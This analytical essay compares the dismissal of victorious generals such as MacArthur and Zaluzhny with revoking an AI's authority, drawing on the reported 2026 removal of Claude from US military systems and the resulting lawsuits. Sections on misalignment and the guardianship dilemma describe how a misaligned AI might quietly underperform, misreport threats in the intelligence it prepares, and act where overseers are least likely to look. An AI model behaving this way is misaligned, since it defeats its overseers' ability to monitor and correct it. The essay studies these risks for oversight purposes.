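# Popular commanders and AI credited with victory: where the comparison breaks down

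## What protects a victorious commander, and what revoking an AI's authority means

A popular commander is a military leader whom the public or the troops credit with success, so that dismissing him harms the government at home or at the front. Rulers have had this problem for as long as they have relied on soldiers, and it could return with artificial intelligence. Armies now use AI to sort intelligence and propose targets, and if a war goes well, the software may get some of the credit. A credited AI is an AI system that leaders, soldiers or the public credit with a military success, rightly or wrongly. If its overseers later distrust it, taking its authority away may be about as hard as dismissing a popular commander.

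Unlike a popular commander, an AI has no voters of its own, though companies sell it and military units come to depend on it. Engineers can copy it, and its operators can in principle switch it off at once. It may also do work that no available person or program can do as well. Some of these differences should make removing it easier and others harder, and it isn't obvious in advance which will matter more.

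No AI has yet held command in a war. The nearest case is the US military's removal of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, during the Iran war of 2026, but Claude only advised people. The record for generals is much longer, so the comparison has to start with them.

### Four protections

Public support is a victorious commander's most obvious protection. A leader who dismisses a hero loses votes, support in the legislature and favorable press coverage, and loses more if an opposition party is ready to take up the hero's cause.

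Troops can protect a commander too. Soldiers who trust him may fight worse under someone else, and officers who owe him their careers may work slowly, leak information or resign. His skill also protects him if nobody else can run the campaign as well, because the government would lose battles by removing him, even if nobody protested. Finally, he may be able to resist the order itself by ignoring it, stalling or, in the extreme case, turning the army on the government.

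Only that last protection, resistance, can stop a dismissal. Public support and scarce skill make a ruler reluctant to dismiss a commander by giving the ruler more to lose. Loyal troops protect a commander in both ways, since the government does not want to lose them and the commander could use them to refuse to go.

### Truman and MacArthur, 1951

General Douglas MacArthur had about as much public support as an American soldier can have. A 1946 poll named him the greatest living American, according to *MacArthur vs. Truman*, an article on History.com. In September 1950, as commander of the United Nations forces in Korea, he turned the war around by landing an army at Inchon, far behind the North Korean lines. Other senior officers had thought the site nearly unusable.

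In August 1950, President Harry Truman considered relieving MacArthur, who had publicly contradicted the administration's policy on Taiwan. Truman raised the possibility with the defense secretary, Louis Johnson, who replied that MacArthur was among the greatest generals of their generation. Truman settled for ordering MacArthur to withdraw the statement. MacArthur's forces landed at Inchon a few weeks later, but a massive Chinese intervention drove his armies back in November. For months afterward, MacArthur argued in public for carrying the war to China, while Truman wanted to keep it inside Korea.

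Truman prepared the dismissal carefully. His diary for 6 and 7 April 1951, published by the Truman Library, records that he had already decided to recall MacArthur, his "Big General", but told nobody. He called in the secretary of defense George Marshall, the secretary of state Dean Acheson, his adviser Averell Harriman and Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and let them consider the question on their own. All four advised relief. Marshall and Bradley, two of the country's most respected soldiers, therefore already supported the order when it went out at one in the morning on 11 April. The same announcement named as successor Lieutenant General Matthew Ridgway, who was already in Korea commanding the Eighth Army, the main ground force. The front had also stabilised. MacArthur learned of his dismissal after an aide heard it on the radio.

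MacArthur's dismissal infuriated much of the public. American Heritage's *Truman Vs. MacArthur* reports that 125,000 telegrams reached Washington within two days, people hanged effigies of the president in many towns, and White House mail ran 20 to 1 against him. Republican leaders met on the morning of the dismissal and decided to turn the anger into a revolt against the whole policy of limited war. MacArthur addressed Congress on 19 April, and the next day some six million people are supposed to have lined his parade route in New York.

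Polls showed less opposition to MacArthur's dismissal than the mail did, because the people who send telegrams are the ones who care most. Swift's *Americans Divided on Truman Firing MacArthur* reports that when Gallup interviewed the public between 16 and 21 April, 66 percent disapproved of the dismissal and 25 percent approved. That was a heavy defeat for Truman, but by less than 3 to 1. Gallup also polled a sample from *Who's Who in America*, a roster of prominent professionals and business leaders, and there 51 percent approved and 46 percent did not. Support for MacArthur also did not necessarily mean support for the war he wanted. Time reported then on a Gallup poll in which 62 percent disapproved of the firing, while three in five wanted the United States to try harder to make peace.

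The Democratic chairmen of two Senate committees, Richard Russell and Tom Connally, arranged joint hearings that gave the anger an outlet. They did so to defuse the crisis, according to the Senate's own account, *Constitutional Crisis Averted*. The hearings ran from 3 May to 27 June, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The committees kept out the press and public but released censored transcripts as the hearings went on. MacArthur testified first, for three days, and claimed that the Joint Chiefs had shared his view of the war. The chiefs contradicted him, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Redacted Testimony Fully Explains Why General MacArthur Was Fired*. Marshall, Bradley and the heads of the three services testified for nineteen days, by American Heritage's count, and conceded nothing. Bradley said that MacArthur's plan would mean fighting "the wrong war" against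 "the wrong enemy".

Late in May another Gallup poll found 19 percent supporting the president's position, 30 percent supporting the general's, and about half undecided. This poll asked about the dispute over the war, whereas the April poll had asked about the firing, so the two don't show that MacArthur's support had halved. There is evidence that most Americans still disapproved of the firing, but public anger had faded. In June MacArthur toured Texas in uniform, attacking the administration's moral weakness. According to American Heritage, the tour finished off his influence because he now sounded like a candidate. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center puts more weight on his Senate testimony, which exposed inconsistencies and extreme positions. On either account, he did much of the damage himself. On 25 June Truman said he was ready to negotiate at the 38th parallel, which MacArthur had fought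 to prevent, and talks began on 10 July. The senators concluded that the president had acted within his constitutional powers.

Firing MacArthur did hurt Truman politically. His approval rating fell to 22 percent, the lowest known for any president according to the History.com article, and he did not run again. A stalemated war and a string of corruption scandals also contributed, so nobody can say how much of the damage came from the firing.

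The case posed no trouble on the other three counts. The officer corps sided with the president, a capable successor was already in the theatre, and MacArthur handed over his command without delay, though he fought the decision in Congress and on the radio. American Heritage notes the irony that civilian control of the military depended that spring on whether the military chose to uphold it. If Bradley and the service chiefs had hedged, the same public anger could have had a much greater effect.

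### Zelensky and Zaluzhny, 2024

A more recent case comes from Ukraine, a country fighting for its existence. General Valerii Zaluzhny led the armed forces when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, and Ukrainians gave him much of the credit for holding Kyiv. In December 2023, after a failed counteroffensive, the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found that 88 percent still trusted him and 72 percent said they would take his dismissal badly.

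President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed Zaluzhny anyway, on 8 February 2024, and replaced him the same day with Oleksandr Syrskyi, the commander of the ground forces. Zaluzhny left without protest. In March the government announced that he would become ambassador to the United Kingdom, and he took up the post that summer. An embassy is a good place for a popular general because the post is honourable and keeps him far from both the troops and the voters.

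The institute's trust figure for Zelensky fell from 77 percent in December to 64 percent in February. The February interviews began before his dismissal of Zaluzhny and ended after it, and the war was going badly, so the dismissal cannot account for the whole drop. Trust in Zaluzhny rose over the same period, and he did not fade afterward as MacArthur had. In polls through 2025, he remained among the most trusted people in the country and ranked as Zelensky's most serious rival in a hypothetical presidential election, which martial law forbids.

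The outcry faded in one country and the affection lasted in the other, but both dismissals held. Public support by itself seems to make removal politically damaging without preventing it. Two cases can't establish much more than that. They are also a biased sample, because in both states the army obeyed and a successor was ready, and a study of dismissals can't include commanders who were too strong to dismiss.

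### The guardianship dilemma

Neither Truman nor Zelensky had much reason to expect a coup, but many rulers do. Political scientists call this problem the guardianship dilemma: an army strong enough to protect the state is also strong enough to threaten it. A ruler who keeps the army weak to avoid that threat leaves the state vulnerable to enemies. In the usual account, a greater outside threat worsens the dilemma because it forces the ruler to strengthen the army.

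In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue that a general who overthrows the government inherits its enemies, a point the usual account leaves out. In their small model, a ruler picks a general and gives him resources, and the general either stays loyal or attempts a coup. Whoever is left then has to face the outside threat. Each side's chance of winning any of these fights is its strength (competence multiplied by resources) divided by the combined strength of both sides. A loyal general who beats the threat keeps the share of benefits he already had, while a usurper who beats it gets everything, though he loses something in the coup even if it succeeds.

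In the example McMahon and Slantchev plot, a general's share is worth 0.25 if he stays loyal, ruling the country is worth 1, and he would lose 0.30 by staging a coup. His competence is 16, and the ruler's own defences have a strength of 1. If she gives him resources of 0.25, his strength is 4, and a coup would succeed four times in five.

- Against an outside threat of size 4 he wins half the time. Loyalty is worth 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 to him, and a coup is worth 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.30 = 0.10. He stays loyal.
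- Against a threat of size 1 he wins four times in five. Loyalty is worth 0.20 and a coup 0.34. He strikes.
- With no threat at all, loyalty is worth 0.25 and a coup 0.50.

The general and his army are the same in each line, and only the enemy differs. A grave threat keeps the general loyal because it makes power less worth seizing.

If the ruler knows how big the threat is, she can always give the general a level of resources that keeps him loyal, although for middling threats this leaves the army weaker than she would like. The danger arises when the general knows more about the threat than she does, which is common because watching the enemy is his job. If she guesses that the threat is small, she under-equips him and may lose the war. If she guesses that it is large, she gives him enough to be dangerous if it turns out small, but still holds some back out of fear. On this account, the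 danger depends much more on uncertainty about the threat than on its severity.

The paper's most useful passage on victorious commanders is *Appendix C*, in the online supplement. The main model stops once the threat has been met, but real rulers have to carry on governing, and according to the appendix, a general who was loyal under threat may not stay loyal after he has defeated it. The ruler could depose him or strip him of resources, but this "may often be difficult". In military regimes, the appendix adds, officers with their own following are hard to purge. A ruler in this position has a perverse reason to keep some enemy alive.

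If a capable general is dangerous, a ruler might prefer a less capable one. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argued this in a 2011 paper about dictators and their viziers. In their account, a competent vizier is better at noticing when the enemy is weak, and so when betrayal would benefit him, so the ruler gives up some competence for loyalty. McMahon and Slantchev reject this trade-off. They object that competence, as Egorov and Sonin define it, has nothing to do with the ability to beat the enemy. Once it does, hiring an incompetent general looks unwise. The ruler has to pay for resources but not for competence, so she should hire the best general available and control him through the resources she gives him.

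McMahon and Slantchev draw their evidence from the case of Saddam Hussein, who has a reputation for promoting loyal incompetents. They traced the 27 other men who sat in the Iraqi high command in the last two years of the war with Iran. After the war, 11 kept their posts and 8 were promoted. Two retired, one died in combat, one died in an accident, and four left no record. Even if Saddam purged all four, he kept or promoted 76 percent of the men, excluding the two who died. This evidence covers one dictator over a short period, and McMahon and Slantchev call it only suggestive, but it counts against the idea that rulers automatically discard victorious commanders after a war.

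In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, Paine distinguishes two ways an army can be disloyal. It can stage a coup, or it can stand aside while rebels or crowds bring the ruler down. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have less reason to save the old one, and Paine thinks dictators fear this more than a coup. The distinction is useful for people thinking about AI, who tend to imagine open revolt, because a guardian that quietly does less than it could is harder to catch.

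McMahon and Slantchev's account of loyalty applies well to an AI. They treat loyalty as whatever behaviour a general's incentives produce in the circumstances, not as a trait he has or lacks, so good conduct in wartime is evidence only about wartime. The information gap also applies, since an AI that sifts the intelligence may shape what its overseers believe about the enemy. The ruler's remedies apply less well. She can limit an AI's resources by restricting its access and permissions. Her other remedy is to recruit generals from families and regions that prosper under the regime, so that they have something to lose, and it is hard to say what the equivalent would be for software.

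### Replacing the system and taking back the role

"Revoking an AI's authority" can mean several different things, and the differences matter more than they do for a general.

Present military AI doesn't have command authority, the recognised power to give orders that forces carry out. Armies use decision-support systems, software that sorts information and proposes options while a human formally decides. The US military's Maven Smart System, a platform that Palantir runs, has language models built into it and combines intelligence and helps to prepare targets in this way. An officer who approves nearly everything on a list he has no time to check has given away more of the decision than the organisation chart shows. Still, the decision remains his in law and in the chain of command, and withdrawing a tool from him is a smaller act than relieving a commander. An AI that could be credited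 with victory in the full sense, because it gave the orders and won, does not yet exist and may never exist.

Revoking an AI's authority means ending, in practice, whatever authority people have delegated to it. An order may end that authority on paper long before it ends in practice. MacArthur lost his authority on paper and in practice at almost the same time. The statement dismissing him went out in the middle of the night, and by morning another man held the command.

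When Truman removed MacArthur, Ridgway took over the command with the same staff, armies and powers, and nobody proposed abolishing the post. Zelensky also replaced his commander and kept the post. Dismissing a general nearly always means putting someone else in the same role, because somebody has to command.

A government that revokes an AI's authority can either replace the system, giving its role to another AI as Ridgway succeeded MacArthur, or take back the role and return it to humans. It could find the first quite easy and the second nearly impossible. Suppose a ministry distrusts the model that plans its air campaign. If a rival company sells one that fits the same platform, the ministry can switch suppliers. That would show that it can discipline a vendor, but not that it can run an air campaign without AI. The new model may also have the same fault if the fault comes from how the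 whole industry trains such models, whereas Ridgway did not inherit MacArthur's vanity with the job.

There are few good precedents among generals for taking back the role, so the historical cases are most useful for understanding the easier of the two acts. Anyone who concludes from Truman's dismissal of MacArthur in 1951 that a determined president can always get his way has to bear that in mind.

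### When removal is worth it

A simple rule puts the four protections on one scale. Remove the commander, or the AI, when

**H > T + P + R**

H is the expected harm of keeping it. T is the capability lost until the replacement performs as well. P is the political and legal damage from the removal. R is the expected harm from resistance or from an incomplete removal. All four must cover the same period and use the same unit, such as lives, ground or money, and in practice all four are guesses.

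Each protection raises a term on the right. Public support raises P, scarce skill raises T, and the ability to resist raises R. Loyal troops raise T if they fight worse under the successor and R if they help the commander stay. In Truman's case P was enormous, but having Ridgway as the successor kept T small, and MacArthur's obedience kept R close to zero. Truman judged that the harm of a general campaigning publicly for a wider war outweighed all three. For an AI, the rule must be applied separately to replacing the system and to taking back the role, because T in particular could be modest for replacing the system and huge for taking back the role.

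P includes the votes a leader would lose, and losing them hurts the leader but perhaps not the country. Anyone using the rule to predict what governments will do should count those votes in full, but anyone using it to judge what a government ought to do should count only the part of P that harms the state, such as a paralysed legislature in the middle of a war. The same distinction applies to H. A hero may threaten the president's re-election without threatening anyone else, and a jealous president will be inclined to describe that as a threat to the country.

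Timing also matters, and its effects are mixed. P should shrink as memories of the victory fade, but T can grow if the people who used to do the work retire or lose practice, and R can grow if the commander uses the time to strengthen their position.

Misalignment belongs in H. A misaligned AI is one whose aims differ from those its overseers intended, whether or not they have noticed. Write q for the probability that the AI is misaligned. Then, roughly,

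H = q × (harm if its aims are wrong) + (1 − q) × (harm from ordinary mistakes).

Wrong aims can do far more harm than ordinary mistakes. Ordinary mistakes vary in their effects, with some favouring the enemy and others only wasting ammunition, and competent staff catch many of them. An AI with wrong aims acts on them whenever it gets the chance, always in the same direction, and if it can model its overseers, it may do so most where they are least likely to look. Greater skill makes a general who shares the government's goals more useful, but it lets a misaligned AI do more harm before anyone stops it. So even when q is small, the harm from wrong aims can dominate the sum and determine the decision.

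After a victory, people will tend to set q too low. Winning proves something about competence, and it is easy to let that spill over into trust. What a victory should do to q depends on a ratio:

odds of misalignment after the victory = odds before × (chance of this victory if misaligned ÷ chance of this victory if aligned).

If a misaligned AI would have fought the war about as well as an aligned one, the ratio is close to 1 and the victory should leave the odds that the AI is aligned about where they were. A misaligned AI might well have fought as well, because losing could have been as bad for its aims as for its overseers', or because it may never have had a good opportunity to turn on them. The general in the worked example likewise stays loyal while facing a threat of size 4 and marches on the palace when the threat is gone. A long war offers many such opportunities, though, and an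 AI that passed up good ones while people watched closely enough to know has earned some trust. Public celebration of the victory adds nothing to the evidence from that monitoring.

The other reason is that the army itself supplies the estimate of the threat. According to *Appendix C*, armies have a motive to misreport the threat when they expect an honest report to bring restrictions on them, and rulers who know this discount even accurate reports. An AI that prepares intelligence assessments would be in the same position, and its overseers may have nobody else who can read the raw material as quickly. Nasser's Egypt had other human sources to compare with its generals' assessments, but it still entered the 1967 Six-Day War with a bad estimate of the threat.

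## The nearest real case: removing Claude from US military systems in 2026

The Pentagon announced that it had finished removing Claude from US military systems about seven months after the order to do so. Its dispute was with Anthropic, over what the military could use the model for.

Claude was already part of ordinary intelligence work when the order came. Defence and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the ruling in one of two lawsuits that followed. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Claude was the first AI model the military approved for its classified networks, according to a March 2026 Reuters article carried by Military Times. Much of the work ran through the Maven Smart System. In a BBC report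 republished by MyJoyOnline, people familiar with Maven said that analysts used it to organise satellite imagery and drone footage, then fed the data to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Officials also used the system to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors.

### The dispute over terms of use

Anthropic had always limited the military's use of Claude. Its terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. Its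 chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI had made possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei. Hegseth told him that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

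The two sides disagree about what Anthropic was asking for. According to *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026), the Pentagon said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful use of a critical tool. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote in a memo of 2 March that Anthropic wanted an "approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that he was referring to a December 2025 meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He also warned in the memo that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He complained, too, that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation that the existing contract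 clearly allowed.

Amodei replied that the two limits applied to broad areas of use and gave Anthropic no part in operational decisions. Before the ban, he had assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation. Anthropic also gave the court unrebutted evidence that it cannot see what the military types into Claude, or alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. On this account, Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the limits, which existed only in the contract.

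A contract can still worry a commander. Thayer (2026) makes the government's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. He argues that the military faces operational uncertainty whenever the vendor of a critical tool reserves control over lawful uses of it.

Yet OpenAI, which took over much of the work, has published similar limits. It announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the ban on Anthropic and later amended the deal to strengthen the protections. In July OpenAI said that its Pentagon contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance and no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These two limits alone therefore don't seem to explain why the Pentagon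 expelled one company and hired the other. Two courts later disagreed about the reason.

### The order and the deadline

President Trump announced the removal on social media at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran. He told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He wrote that the company would keep serving the Pentagon for at most six months to allow a transition to "a better and more patriotic service".

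Anthropic therefore had to keep supplying a model that the government was calling a security risk, with a war about to start. Trump threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition. Amodei had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, under two laws. Michael was still negotiating the next morning, when he emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, or by the start of September.

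Several civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access at once, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended it on 3 March, and the Treasury had removed the models by the end of that week. These agencies probably depended on Claude much less than military intelligence did. Some defence contractors also expected an easy transition. Lockheed Martin forecast "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single language-model vendor.

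### How the users reacted

Many people inside the Pentagon did not want to lose Claude. One contractor told Reuters in March that career IT staff hated the order because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". The contractor thought Claude was the best model available and said Grok, xAI's rival model, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build workflows (series of automated tasks). Developers were unhappy about losing the agents they had built to sift large amounts of data.

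Some people also expected the ban to end. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Officials and contractors said they had to decide whether to switch quickly to another supplier or leave Anthropic in a way that would let them return.

Others complied without enthusiasm. One official called the change wasteful but said staff were following the order because "no one wants to end their career over this". Some had gone back to Microsoft Excel for work they used to give Claude, such as searching large datasets. A senior official said developers were frustrated at losing Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but should not rely on a single tool.

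Some of Claude's users were stalling, as a dismissed general's loyal officers might. They stalled because they had put months of work into tools that ran on Claude and saw little point in rebuilding them if the ban might not last. This kind of delay raises R, the resistance term in the rule for removal. None of the people Reuters interviewed described anyone openly refusing the order.

By September, Michael was describing much happier users. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) quotes him as saying the transition had "been great". Michael said soldiers on Maven who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked them "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. He had negotiated the break with Anthropic, so he had an interest in calling the change a success, just as the contractors had an interest in avoiding extra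 work. Companies also released better models between March and September, so both accounts could have been accurate when they were given.

Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home got as much done as four hours on government systems. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, where users could not build agents or connect the AI to their inboxes, rather than the replacement models.

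### Minutes or months

Estimates of how long the removal would take varied enormously because people were estimating different tasks. Swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, and a source close to Palantir told the magazine the swap was simple. But the Pentagon also has to approve the new model for classified use. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, called software changes there "excruciating" and said even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

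Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, gave Reuters the longest estimate, saying that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor said only that recertification could take months. Palantir had also used Claude Code to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows, and one of Reuters's sources said the company would have to rebuild parts of the software.

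The need to retrain users takes longer to show up in a schedule. Each model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and people who had used Claude for months had learned which prompts worked badly and which answers needed checking. They would still be watching for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, expected a slightly higher risk of it in the early stages.

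A new model can therefore be running on the network long before a unit works as well with it as it did with the old one. The loss of capability, T, lasts until the unit recovers, so an official who reports only that the new model is in place has not said whether the unit has recovered.

If the Pentagon's announcement of 5 October is right, the removal took 220 days from Trump's post, well under Saunders's estimate. He was talking about replacement in general, and the Pentagon may have hurried its approvals or started some of them earlier. The Pentagon also did not say in the announcement how well the new systems were performing.

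### When the Pentagon stopped using Claude

The six months ran out in late August, before the Pentagon had finished. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the work had moved. He said all the Maven work had moved "months ago" and the Pentagon would finish the rest by the end of the month.

On 5 October a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", and a spokesperson gave MeriTalk the same statement. The BBC had asked because several people, including former defence officials and contractors, had told its reporters that Claude was still in wide use. They said the Pentagon had used it as recently as the week before, and they listed its uses as research, analysis, intelligence gathering and military operations against Iran.

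Most of this is compatible with what Michael had said. If a tenth of the work remained on 10 September, some staff would still have been using Claude late in the month. But the accounts conflict over Maven. Several of the BBC's sources described Claude as embedded in it, and Kahn thought this explained why the removal took so long. If Michael was right, the Maven work had been over for months. Both accounts can be true only if the late use of Claude was outside Maven, and neither the BBC's sources nor Michael said where it was.

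The word "ceased" may also have been too broad. One of the BBC's sources said Pentagon employees had used Anthropic's tools throughout the dispute, including Mythos, a later model that is especially good at finding flaws in software. The California court cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying Mythos in April. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling.

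On 20 November CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", and not for the things Anthropic refuses to do, according to *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a Freedom Bunker repost that quotes the interview. His answer does not exclude other uses. He also said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a different list from the two limits in the court record.

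Unlike MacArthur's dismissal, the removal of Claude has no single date. The order, the deadline, the move off Maven and the last use came at different times. Outsiders know when the last two happened only from people with a stake in the answer.

### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, it challenged Hegseth's and Trump's orders and the designation under a military procurement law. In the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, it challenged the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

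The first rulings went in different directions. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the orders and the designation before her. Her injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude and left it free to move lawfully to other suppliers. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed a contained financial risk to one company against courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". The war therefore made Claude harder to give up, but it also made judges less willing to interfere with the removal.

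Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for public criticism, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. The procurement law concerns an adversary who might sabotage a system, and Lin saw no sign that officials really feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude just days before he called the company a risk, and Michael had kept negotiating after the designation. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI.

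A week later, Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that Michael was standing by the blacklist and that the administration was not entirely united about Anthropic.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. That law also covers a company that might "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority decided that the manipulation need not be malicious. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report published by myMotherLode, says the judges accepted that the company may have "noble intentions" but based their decision on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They cited Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes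 Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained AI models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

According to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority needed only to find Hegseth's decision reasonable, and it resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Two episodes weighed heavily with the majority. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and Anthropic had claimed that a possible military operation would break its terms.

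Lin had looked at what seem to be the same events and concluded little from them. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. She found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the operation.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical analysis of the ruling, sets out the rest of the majority's reasoning. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could tamper with a deployed model, but the judges thought it enough that the company trains Claude and could supply updates. They excused the lack of advance process because the Iran war had started within days of the dispute. They attributed the designation to the failed contract talks and found no causal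 link to Anthropic's public statements. Lin had reached the opposite conclusion about that link.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that FASCSA required the same kind of malicious intent as the procurement law. She wrote that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the sort of risk that justifies a blacklist, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

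On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026). A week later, 17 former national security officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, filed a brief in support. According to MeriTalk, they called the designation "a sham process" because Hegseth had announced it four days before he made the formal determination. They also warned that AI companies would stop building in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could get them blacklisted. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians also urged a rehearing.

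The government opposed the request for a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad importance, Foretek reported. Courts rarely grant such petitions, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In November the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* as ongoing.

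Neither court forced the Pentagon to keep using Claude. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI vendor, but she struck down the punishment that went with the choice. The legal part of P for the Pentagon came mostly from trying to cut Anthropic off from other customers too. If the Pentagon had just let the contract lapse, Anthropic would have had much less to sue over.

The D.C. Circuit's reading of FASCSA, if it survives, would also help a government that distrusts an AI supplier but can't prove bad intent. Officials would need reasonable grounds to fear that the company might manipulate its product. The former officials' warning applies here, because the government could also easily use this power against a company that is only being cautious.

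### How far the case applies

Michael based his case for removing Claude on Anthropic's restrictions and on whether the military could trust the company. His memo also mentioned hidden biases and the danger that Claude's behaviour might drift, but the Pentagon was not trying to get rid of a misaligned AI, and Hegseth wanted to use Claude more and with fewer conditions.

A government can tolerate using a model it likes for six more months even if it distrusts the company that makes it. If officials had believed that the model itself had the wrong aims, every extra day of using it to sort intelligence in a war could have done harm, and H would have been far larger. They might have accepted the sudden loss of capability that the Pentagon chose to avoid in 2026. The removal took seven months during a war, with users slow to comply, so its length does not establish how fast the Pentagon could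 have moved in an emergency.

Claude also held no command. In March, Kahn described the military's version as closer to a chatbot than to an autonomous agent, with no connection to weapons. Removing an AI commander would also mean choosing its replacement, possibly in the middle of a battle.

The fighting was still going on, so Claude had not been credited with victory like a general who becomes a national hero after a war. Public reaction to the ban was mostly about Anthropic's stance. The staff who resisted needed Claude for their daily work, and that need might have been weaker in peacetime, when a victorious commander's fame can be greatest.

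The Pentagon replaced Claude rather than giving its work back to people. It signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of what happened with Anthropic. The clearest sign of people taking back any of the work is the return to Excel in March, which the official in Reuters's report mentioned as an example of the drawbacks of removing Claude.

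## Who gets the credit for a victory, and whether an AI can be popular

Dismissing an AI might seem to do no political damage, because nobody can vote for a language model. MacArthur's admirers could vote against Truman's party, and Zaluzhny's could vote for Zaluzhny himself if Ukraine held an election. On this argument, P, the political and legal damage from a removal, is limited to what the vendor's lawyers and lobbyists can inflict.

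An AI can't stand for office, but leaders could still lose votes by removing one. Voters punish leaders for taking away things they value, as when a government closes a well-loved hospital. The argument that leaders can safely remove a victorious AI therefore works only if the public would not much mind losing it.

### Credit, trust and attachment

The word "popular" covers several distinct attitudes. People give a commander credit when they hold him responsible for a success. They trust him when they are willing to rely on him for the next one. They are attached to him when they would miss him even if his successor did the job just as well.

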